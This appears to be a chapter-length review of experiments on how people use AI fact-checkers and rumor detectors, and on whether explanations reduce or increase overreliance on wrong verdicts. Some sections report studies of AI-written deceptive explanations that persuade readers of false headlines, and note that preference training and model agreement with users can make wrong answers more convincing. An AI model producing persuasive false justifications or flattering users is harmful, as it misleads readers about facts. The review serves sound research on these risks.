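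Guo and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could help people judge claims. They divided 48 people, from four levels of education, into four groups. These are the groups' average scores on claims newer than GPT-4o's training data.

| Help | Claims judged correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 68% |
| Search engine | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 78% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 82% |

People who used GPT-4o did better than unaided people and better than the model alone, which scored 71%. They must have corrected at least a quarter of its mistakes. On older claims, the average score was 83% with GPT-4o and 78% with the search engine.

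Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o consistently helped people more than the search engine did, but in their results the search engine was slightly more helpful to people with master's-level education on older claims and to undergraduates on newer ones. Each of these comparisons had only three people per group, so small differences in favor of either tool mean little. The study also doesn't report separately how people did when GPT-4o was wrong, so although the results for average accuracy are encouraging, we can't tell how many wrong verdicts people accepted.

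### When an AI doubts true headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, studied a much larger sample of 2,159 Americans. Participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. They saw either no fact-checks, ones written by people, or ones written by ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. Another group could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-checks.

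ChatGPT was good at recognizing false headlines but poor at confirming true ones.

| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 3 | 0 |
| False | 4 | 18 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |

DeVerna and colleagues found that human-written fact-checks raised discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, by 18.1 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points when participants had to see them, although this change was not statistically significant.

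The difference probably comes more from which headlines the fact-checks confirmed than from how they were written. The human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by 15.6 points and hardly affected belief in false ones. Readers evidently needed help recognizing true headlines, and ChatGPT confirmed only three of them.

ChatGPT's mistakes also made people's beliefs less accurate. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. These six headlines account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point fall in discernment, so the small overall change mostly reflects larger effects on a few headlines.

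The effect of "unsure" answers matters for rumors because "unverified" is often the right verdict on a new one. ChatGPT's unsure answers often stated that an event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about whether it had happened. Some readers may have taken this as mild support. Only two false headlines were in this category, though, so the rise in belief could have been due to something particular to them.

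The effects on sharing were similarly mixed. People were 11.1 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled true, but also 9.8 points more willing to share false headlines it had labeled uncertain.

When DeVerna and colleagues showed ChatGPT's fact-checks to everyone in a group, they found no significant increase in belief in false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. When the same fact-checks were optional, people who chose to see one were 29 points more likely to believe such a headline than those who didn't. This gap may exist because people who opened many fact-checks were already more inclined to believe headlines.

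### Journalists and crowdworkers

People with more experience of checking claims may be better at resisting a wrong verdict. Schmitt and colleagues tested 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists with a simulated detector that rated eight news items from 0% to 100% truthful. The researchers deliberately made two ratings wrong, giving a true item a low rating and a fake item a high one. One group saw only the ratings, another also saw highlighted text and a readability score, and a third saw human-written explanations, which the researchers describe as an idealized version of what future systems might produce.

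Crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% on their own to 82% with the detector, while journalists' rose from 88% to 89%. These figures combine all three versions of the detector, so they don't isolate the effect of adding explanations.

Schmitt and colleagues conclude that written explanations improved crowdworkers' performance, because the accuracy of crowdworkers who saw them did not differ significantly from that of journalists. But only ten journalists saw the written explanations, so even a sizable difference might not have been significant. The difference also wasn't significant among participants who saw only the ratings. Comparing crowdworkers who saw written explanations with those who didn't would have been more informative.

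Both crowdworkers and journalists caught some of the detector's mistakes. The detector rated six of the eight items correctly, so anyone who followed all its ratings would have scored 75%. Crowdworkers averaged 82%, so they must have judged at least 28% of the wrongly rated items correctly. For journalists, the minimum is 56%.

The researchers also measured how far people moved toward the detector's rating. Someone who first rated an item 80% truthful, saw a rating of 20% and then settled on 50% would score 0.5 for moving halfway. Journalists and crowdworkers both moved less toward wrong ratings than toward right ones, and journalists resisted the wrong ratings more. But both groups became less accurate on the two wrongly rated items after seeing the detector's output.

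The researchers' term for this, "blind trust", is too strong because people did treat wrong ratings differently from right ones. The comparison also combines the three versions of the detector, so it doesn't show that explanations made people follow wrong ratings more often. It does suggest that a wrong rating can mislead people even when the mistake should be easy to notice, since the researchers chose one clearly true and one clearly fake item for that reason. Mistakes about a doubtful rumor would probably be harder to notice.

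Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transparency*, reanalyzed the same experiment. People who saw explanations found the system more useful and easier to understand. Of those who saw only the ratings, 20% asked for more information about how the detector had reached them, compared with 8% of those who saw written explanations.

Median accuracy was higher with written explanations, but people's scores also varied more. Some people may have used the explanations to catch mistakes while others were misled by them. The analysis doesn't test this, and with only eight items, each wrong answer lowers a person's score by 12.5 points.

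The paper also warns that explanations can make people overconfident, but it reports no comparison of people's confidence with their accuracy. Si and colleagues did measure confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. People who had help were overconfident, averaging more than 0.6 on claims they judged wrongly. But people who saw only explanations were less confident than those who saw only passages, whether they were right or wrong. Overconfidence may therefore be a problem with any kind of help.

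### Does the explanation add to the harm of a wrong verdict?

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) directly tested what a wrong explanation of a rumor adds to a wrong verdict, which the earlier experiments in this section don't show. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, they gave one group only the AI's label, "true" or "false", and another group the label with an explanation. About half the labels were deliberately wrong.

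The experiment with news headlines involved 589 people. The earlier version, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), gives a total of 1,192 people, but about half of them judged trivia statements instead.

The researchers used GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, to write an honest and a deceptive explanation for each headline. For example, one fake headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organization, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation backed this up with details of a nationwide bus tour. The researchers generated several explanations per headline and filtered out poor ones, so the experiment tested relatively polished deception.

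Participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), then saw the AI's feedback and could change their rating. The table shows the effects that Danry and colleagues report for wrong feedback, in points on that scale.

| | False headlines labeled "true" | True headlines labeled "false" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the wrong label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding an explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

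The wrong label alone accounted for most of the harm but, judging by these figures, adding an explanation increased the label's effect by a little over 40%.

The figures for true headlines may be too large, because the statistical model they come from includes interaction terms, which measure how an effect differs between true and false headlines. If −0.72 is such a term, the further effect on true headlines is the sum of −0.72 and the 0.32 for false headlines, or −0.40. The explanation would still have done harm, but less than it appears from the table.

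Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that the rating scale left more room for deceptive explanations to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline 4.5 can move up by only half a point after an honest explanation, but down by 3.5 points after a deceptive one. The larger changes therefore don't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

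Reflective thinking and knowledge of the topic didn't seem to protect people from being misled. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better at resisting wrong feedback. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. But they rated their own knowledge after rating the headline, so believing it may have made them feel more knowledgeable.

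Faulty logic reduced the harm in some cases. The researchers called an explanation logically valid if the verdict had to be right whenever the explanation was true. In Eastbrook, "the samples were clean before the fire" would be an invalid reason for calling the warning false, because the fire could have contaminated the water later. "Nothing from the warehouse can reach the water supply" would be a valid reason even if it were untrue.

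Invalid explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than valid ones did, a difference about as large as the extra effect of adding an explanation. For true headlines labeled "false", the difference between invalid and valid explanations was 0.31 points and not statistically significant. These two estimates are so similar that the experiment gives little support to Danry and colleagues' conclusion that logical validity matters for false headlines but not for true ones.

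They suggest teaching people to recognize invalid arguments. This might help readers reject the Eastbrook explanation about samples taken before the fire. It wouldn't help with a valid argument based on an invented fact, and invented facts were the most common flaw Guo and colleagues found.

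## Why do wrong explanations convince people?

Danry and colleagues found that a wrong label misled people more when it came with an explanation. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this, and what might help depends on which is correct. Making explanations easier to check might help if people are mainly trying to save effort, but it won't do much good if they treat any explanation as a sign of competence.

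### An explanation as a sign of competence

People may be persuaded because there is an explanation, whatever it contains. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) builds on an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a request without a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason for going first.

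Eiband and colleagues ran the same kind of test with software. They gave 30 people a mock diet app and asked them to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. A third of the people saw no explanations, a third saw real ones, and a third saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

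| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The groups were too small to show that empty explanations work as well as real ones. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised users the best result if they followed the recommendation, "since it was calculated by the algorithm". That promise could persuade people even though the reason given for it is worthless. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. The group without explanations apparently never saw the promise.

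Later studies of empty explanations had conflicting results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes a study in which empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when people thought the explanation came from a human. Empty explanations also made human content moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators.

An experiment with health claims provides stronger evidence against this account. In *Right, No Matter Why*, Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues (2023) asked 300 people to rate ten statements from −10 (certainly false) to 10 (certainly true). Participants then saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw a deliberately poor explanation, which might be vague, support the opposite conclusion or discuss cats when the statement was about humans. The third saw the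 verdict with a plausible explanation by ChatGPT. Five of the ten verdicts were wrong, and these are the averages for those five.

| | Verdict alone | Poor explanation | Plausible explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved toward the wrong verdict | 55% | 59% | 72% |
| Changed sides, or took a side after having no opinion | 26% | 25% | 37% |

People who saw poor explanations followed the verdicts about as often as people who saw only the verdict, which suggests that not just any explanation is persuasive. Of the people who saw poor explanations, 42% complained about the quality of the advice. Perhaps they ignored the explanation and relied on the verdict alone.

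Sergeeva and colleagues also found that people's stated trust in the system was only weakly related to how much they changed their ratings, especially when the explanations were plausible. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that explanations work mainly by making the system seem competent.

### When checking isn't worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain. In a simplified version of this idea, someone checks only if

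$$qB > C$$

where $q$ is how likely they think the answer is to be wrong, $B$ is the benefit of catching a mistake, and $C$ is the cost of checking. Suppose a person expects one answer in five to be wrong. If each right answer pays 50 cents, checking is worth an average of 10 cents. If it pays one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on mazes with four possible exits. An AI picked an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and when the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. In small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with the path as without it. But in large mazes, 50 squares by 50, where following a path is much less work than solving the maze, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers. The researchers had expected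 the path to help in medium mazes too.

To reduce overreliance, the explanation also had to be easy to use. When it gave the path in words, such as "left, left, up, right", people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without an explanation. This is further evidence against the idea that any explanation inspires trust. When the path instead turned blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the payment from one cent to 50 cents per maze also reduced overreliance.

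This account implies that as a rumor detector becomes more accurate, readers have less reason to check any particular verdict, so they may miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes. The stakes also vary between readers. Being wrong about the water in Eastbrook may make a resident ill but matters little to someone in another country. Checking would take the resident a lot of effort, though, because they would have to find the utility's results and work out whether the samples were taken before or after the fire.

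Mazes also differ from rumors in that the mistake is visible. Anyone who follows a wrong path through a maze will see it hit a wall, but someone who reads a paragraph about clean water samples can't tell from the text alone whether the samples exist.

### Explanations that can't be checked

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI labels a movie review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader can't tell from the highlights whether the label is right, because the review might end by calling the movie terrible.

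To support their argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments and ask whether people working with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. In all five tasks where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, the combination did better. In the other 24 tasks, where the explanation didn't let them check, the combination did better in only three, and in those it also did better when people saw the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation.

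The pattern may look neater than it is, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable, presumably knowing how each experiment had turned out. They acknowledge that checkability is a matter of degree. They also set a high standard, since an explanation can improve people's decisions without making those decisions better than the AI's.

By their argument, faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. Yellow highlighting on "tap water" may be faithful, but it doesn't help anyone check the water. It could even lead a reader to reject a correct verdict because the reason looks so bad. A link to the utility's water test results, with their dates, would be more useful, even if the detector never used them.

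Some explanations let a reader confirm one answer but not the opposite one. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, test results showing contamination could confirm the Eastbrook warning, but clean samples taken before the fire wouldn't settle whether it is true. A reader also needs to know enough to see why the sampling date matters.

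Evidence that people can check helps only if they check it. Participants in Si and colleagues' study accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts even though they had the source passages in front of them, so the effort account and the verifiability argument may both be partly right.

Accepting a wrong verdict can be a reasonable decision. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, it makes sense to accept the AI's answer, even though it will very occasionally be wrong. They propose judging reliance by whether the AI could be expected to do better than the person, not by how a single case turned out. By that standard, many of Si and colleagues' participants behaved sensibly, since GPT-3.5 was right more often than unaided people.

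### Fluent text and quotations

Plausible explanations had a large effect in Sergeeva and colleagues' experiment. The AI gave wrong verdicts on five statements. For three of these, most participants had answered correctly before they saw the AI's advice. Verdicts without explanations reversed none of these majorities, verdicts with poor explanations reversed one, and verdicts with plausible explanations reversed all three.

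A plausible explanation made less difference when the verdict was right. On average, 66% of people moved toward a right verdict when it came with a plausible explanation, and 60% did when they saw the verdict alone. That is a gap of six points, compared with 17 for wrong verdicts. The statements were different, so this comparison is rough.

These results don't show that fluent writing is persuasive in itself. The poor explanations were often irrelevant or contradictory, so people may have been responding to the better arguments in the plausible ones. To test the effect of fluency, an experiment would have to keep the argument the same and change only the writing.

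Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong. They suggest this is partly because developers train models to produce coherent, helpful text, and partly because models tend to agree with their users. People may accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe. Expertise could help, since a doctor may spot flawed reasoning or invented facts in an explanation whose technical terms impress a patient.

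Some participants in Si and colleagues' experiment mentioned quotations as a reason for believing wrong explanations. A quotation looks like evidence that a reader can check, but it may be invented, taken out of context or irrelevant. These comments are only weak evidence that quotations made the explanations more convincing, because the experiment didn't compare the same explanations with and without quotations.

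### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure they call error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A rater first judges whether an answer is correct without seeing the justification. The same rater or another one then judges it with the justification. The score is

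$$v_{\text{bal}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g=0}^{1}\sum_{k=0}^{1} P(c_j = 1 \mid G = g,\; c_0 = k)$$

where $G$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Likewise, $c_0$ is 1 if the judgment without the justification was right, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judgment with it was right. The formula sorts answers into four groups and gives each group equal weight, however many answers it contains.

For example, suppose a reader judges 100 verdicts from a detector that is right 90% of the time.

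| Detector's verdict | Reader's judgment without the justification | Number of verdicts | Judged correctly with the justification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Accepted | 70 | 70 (100%) |
| Right | Rejected | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Wrong | Accepted | 5 | 1 (20%) |
| Wrong | Rejected | 5 | 3 (60%) |

The score is (1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.65. A reader who accepted every verdict would judge 90% of them correctly but score only 0.5, so the measure doesn't reward blind agreement. A reader who ignored the justifications would also score 0.5, so 0.65 looks like an improvement. But the reader now catches four of the ten wrong verdicts instead of five. Researchers can show this only by reporting the results for wrong verdicts separately, as Zhu and colleagues do.

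Zhu and colleagues tested seven language models on mathematics and factual questions, mostly with other language models as raters. The more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters were worse at recognizing their wrong answers. Training on people's preferences seemed to have a similar effect. When raters had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem from the small open model Tulu 3.1, its justification led them to reject the answer 72% of the time before this training and 60% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the training makes justifications for wrong answers sound more convincing.

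Question difficulty might explain part of the difference between models. A strong model makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where raters are also likely to struggle. Sorting answers by the first judgment only partly corrects for this. There are also few mistakes to study, since a model that gets 95% of 200 questions right leaves only ten wrong answers to divide between two groups.

Rewriting the justifications in simpler or more orderly language didn't reliably help, and on school mathematics it lowered the score for all three models tested. On factual questions, scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086 when a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten justification marked the doubtful ones. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that people need information they can use to check an answer. The experiment is a poor test of the effort account, though, because language models don't get tired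 or bored.

There is much less evidence from people. Zhu and colleagues asked 19 students to judge answers to mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgments out of 152. Zhu and colleagues report high agreement between the students and the language-model raters, but it was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which researchers usually call moderate. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the raters with people on factual questions, which are closer to rumors.

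### Are causal explanations more persuasive?

A causal explanation could be especially convincing because it seems to show why something happened. Experiments on causal diagrams and technical detail are relevant, but they did not study rumors.

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) tested whether accurate causal diagrams help people make everyday choices. One question was how a new college student could avoid gaining weight, and the diagram showed how diet, exercise and other factors affect weight. Another was what a man with type 2 diabetes should do about a fast-food dinner with friends. The table shows the share of people who chose the best answer.

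| Question and participants | No diagram | Causal diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, general sample | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes, people without personal experience of it | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Diabetes, people with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |

Only 23 people had type 2 diabetes, so the last difference could easily be due to chance. Another experiment with new participants confirmed the other two results and measured confidence. With the diagram, the share of people who were very confident about the weight question fell from 83% to about 70%, while confidence on the diabetes question rose among people without diabetes.

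The diagrams therefore made people less sure on a familiar topic and more sure on an unfamiliar one. All the diagrams were accurate, so the experiments didn't test how people would respond to a wrong one. But readers often know little about the subject of a new rumor, and they might accept a wrong diagram because they have nothing to compare it with.

*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) reports a similar loss of accuracy among 337 people who answered questions about health and money. They chose the right answer 61.6% of the time without causal information, 53.5% with causal text and 50.1% with a diagram. People who relied entirely on the diagram tended to do better. Those who found that the text only partly matched their beliefs tended to do worse, perhaps because they had trouble combining it with what they already believed.

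Irrelevant technical detail can also make an explanation more appealing. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* describes experiments in which the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones just restated the finding. Some of each also included irrelevant neuroscience. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, people found explanations more satisfying when they included the neuroscience, and a follow-up study found that this effect was stronger for bad explanations. People could usually choose the better of two explanations, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain.

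*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites findings that people prefer longer explanations and ones with more causal factors. The evidence that pictures persuade people is weaker. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* cites two reviews and several other studies that failed to reproduce an early result about the persuasive effect of brain images, so a causal graph may not be persuasive just because it looks scientific.

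CausalMamba's graph could have the same appeal as irrelevant neuroscience, since the paper defines its arrows only by how similar tweets are. But readers can find an explanation satisfying without believing a verdict because of it. The experiments with CMA-R and CausalMamba described earlier didn't test how readers respond to causal explanations of rumors. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same graph, calling the arrows "causes" for one group and "similar posts" for the other, and comparing how many wrong verdicts each group accepts.

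### When explanations make people suspicious

Explanations can also reduce trust, as Seo and colleagues' charts did. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations never increased people's stated trust in a classifier, and reduced it when the classifier was 97% accurate. Perhaps people expected human-like reasons and were put off by what they saw. When the classifier was 76% accurate, people followed it most readily if the explanations reflected how it worked, and distrusted it most if the explanations were random.

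Explanations can also make people trust a system too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A rumor detector with strange but faithful explanations could lose readers' trust in the same way, even if its verdicts were usually right.

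Attentive readers catch mistakes that are visible in an explanation, such as a path through a wall or a paragraph that contradicts itself. They can also resist a fluent explanation if they have some other basis for judging the answer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. Participants read the lyrics, could listen to a short clip and made their own choice before seeing an AI's prediction, which was right half the time. Some also saw a bogus explanation that ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

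Fewer people followed the AI when it came with these explanations, yet the group that saw them reported trusting it more than the other group did. Only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the trust result is uncertain. But if the researchers had asked only about trust, they might have concluded that the bogus explanations made people rely on the AI more.

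## Which ways of explaining reduce overreliance?

A remedy for overreliance should make people reject more wrong verdicts without making them reject many right ones. Researchers have tried changing what explanations contain, delaying them, and leaving more of the judgment to the reader. Some experiments used news claims and others used exam problems or photographs of meals, so the results may not all carry over to rumors.

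### Explaining why the detector is uncertain

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people each assessed eight claims from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim they saw an AI's verdict, a certainty score, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the certainty score, and a third read a sentence that only restated the verdict and the score.

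One claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart and never generate the energy it took to build. The AI correctly labeled this false, but with only 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the original quotation was that a windmill on a good site could repay its construction energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed matching and conflicting phrases, such as "expended to" in the evidence and "invested in building" in the claim. One participant found some of the uncertainty explanations "very contradictory and confused".

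Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used right verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, so neither explanation noticeably helped them tell the two apart. But each group judged fewer than 300 wrong verdicts, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few points.

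The researchers suggest that explanations that point to specific evidence may reduce overreliance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which contains a later version of the study, also credits the evidence with limiting the risk from persuasive explanations. But the study had no comparison group without access to the evidence, so it can't show that the evidence reduced overreliance.

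People may also have accepted few wrong verdicts because anyone with a slight doubt could choose "do more research" without having to decide that the AI was wrong. Si and colleagues made people answer "true" or "false", and their participants accepted 57% of wrong verdicts even when they saw passages as well as an explanation.

The original plan for *Show me the evidence* was to ask people for a true-or-false answer too. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. The trial sessions had only three participants, but their behavior suggests that readers with good evidence and plenty of time may have little need for the AI's verdict.

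People who received explanations were less likely to open all the evidence. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, but it could do harm if an explanation misreported its sources. Some participants said they became suspicious when the explanation didn't match the evidence, which people could notice only by opening the evidence.

The certainty score affected people more than the type of explanation did. They used 63% of the verdicts with scores above 50% and 47% of those with lower scores. But following the score didn't help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

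Better evidence about sources comes from a question-answering experiment by Kim and colleagues, which *Show me the evidence* cites. People relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The links may have helped partly by making people think harder about the answer. The researchers had checked that the sources were accurate, so a list of unreliable sources might not have the same benefit.

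Another option is to show passages instead of a language model's explanation. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* caught more of the AI's errors that way. The AI answered questions about science news articles on threatened animals, and 30% of its answers were wrong. However, the researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. A model instructed to look for errors might have been more helpful.

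### Arguing for and against the answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of text that language models show their users. They gave difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam to people who had finished high school, who could follow the subject but usually couldn't solve the problems.

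Each person judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, and earned 25 cents for each right judgment. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw one of the following:

- the reasoning trace, which is the text that the model DeepSeek R1 generated before its answer
- a summary of that trace
- an argument for the answer, written afterwards by a different model
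- arguments both for and against the answer

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers judged correct}}{\text{all answers judged correct}}$$

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so someone who accepts ten answers, four of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%. It differs from overreliance because it depends on how often the AI is right. A person who accepts everything has a false trust of 50% if the AI is right half the time but only 5% if it is right 95% of the time, even though they miss every mistake in both cases.

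| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, false trust was lower with all four kinds of explanation than with the answer alone, which contradicts their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments reduced it. Both the two-sided arguments and the summaries led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although Palod and colleagues state that only the two-sided arguments did.

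People still accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw two-sided arguments, 47% compared with 58% when they saw only the argument in favor. But each group had only 25 people, who judged about 100 wrong answers in total, so even this 11-point difference could be due to chance. People who saw both sides also accepted fewer right answers, 68% instead of 74%. Si and colleagues' paired explanations of Wikipedia claims had the same trade-off.

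People were poor judges of which text explained the AI's reasoning. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 57% for the reasoning trace, even though a different model had written the argument after the AI had answered. People accepted 87% of the answers when they found the reasoning trace helpful and 36% when they didn't.

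Most readers of the Eastbrook post don't know whether the water is safe, just as participants in the experiment by Palod and colleagues didn't know the answers. But the readers can look for the utility's notice, whereas Palod and colleagues designed their experiment so that participants couldn't check the answers elsewhere. An argument against a rumor verdict might be most useful if it included what to look up.

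### Making people think before they see the answer

Another approach is to slow people down. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt the habit of accepting an AI's suggestion. In one, people made their own decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it. In another, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in a third they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

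The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them with estimates of carbohydrates and flavor similarity. For one meal in four, it failed to recognize the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. The table shows how well participants identified the correct ingredient.

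| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 points but hardly changed overall accuracy, which implies that they made people less accurate when the AI was right. If one in four AI suggestions was wrong, the published averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right was about 72% with immediate explanations and about 67% with the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, people did much better with no AI than with the forcing designs.

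These figures combine all three forcing designs, so they don't show the effect of judging first on its own. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three, although each had fewer participants than the combined group. People also thought the systems with forcing designs were more complex.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs may mostly help people who enjoy thinking hard, but their evidence for this is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ingredients rose by a similar amount among people who enjoyed thinking more (from 8% to 29%) and among the rest (from 9% to 26%). The groups differed more clearly on the harder task of also choosing the best replacement.

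Judging first would probably work less well for rumors. Anyone looking at the photograph could spot the ingredient the AI had missed, but a first opinion about the water in Eastbrook would often be a guess. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, everyone rated the headlines before seeing the AI's feedback, and wrong explanations still misled them. Judging first may have reduced the harm, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step.

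Forcing designs also failed in a study cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three such designs did not reduce the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people who enjoyed thinking less than others did.

### Letting people correct the system

*Believe it or not* (Nguyen, Kharosekar and colleagues, 2018) describes a rumor detector that lets people change what it relies on. The system finds news articles about a claim and estimates whether each headline supports or denies it. It also estimates each source's reputation from how often the source has supported true claims and denied false ones. It then combines these estimates into a verdict. Users can change any estimate with a slider, and the verdict updates immediately.

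This makes some errors easy to find. One false claim was that the golfer Tiger Woods was serving a suspension after failing a drug test. Many of the articles denied it, but the system misjudged 80% of the headlines. It had apparently learned from unrelated articles in its training data to treat the words "Tiger Woods" as a sign that a headline supported a claim. This is much like the Paul Walker shortcut, except that a reader who saw a denial marked as support could correct the error.

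The researchers compared 58 people who could use sliders to change the information they saw with 51 who saw the same information but couldn't change it. Participants judged five news claims and stated their confidence in each answer. For each claim, they could win up to 20 points if they were right or lose up to 20 if they were wrong.

People with sliders averaged 1.7 points more per claim, but the difference was not statistically significant. They did better on the three claims where the system was less accurate. On the two where it was accurate, typical scores were about the same, but the lowest-scoring quarter did worse with sliders, probably because some people changed estimates that were right.

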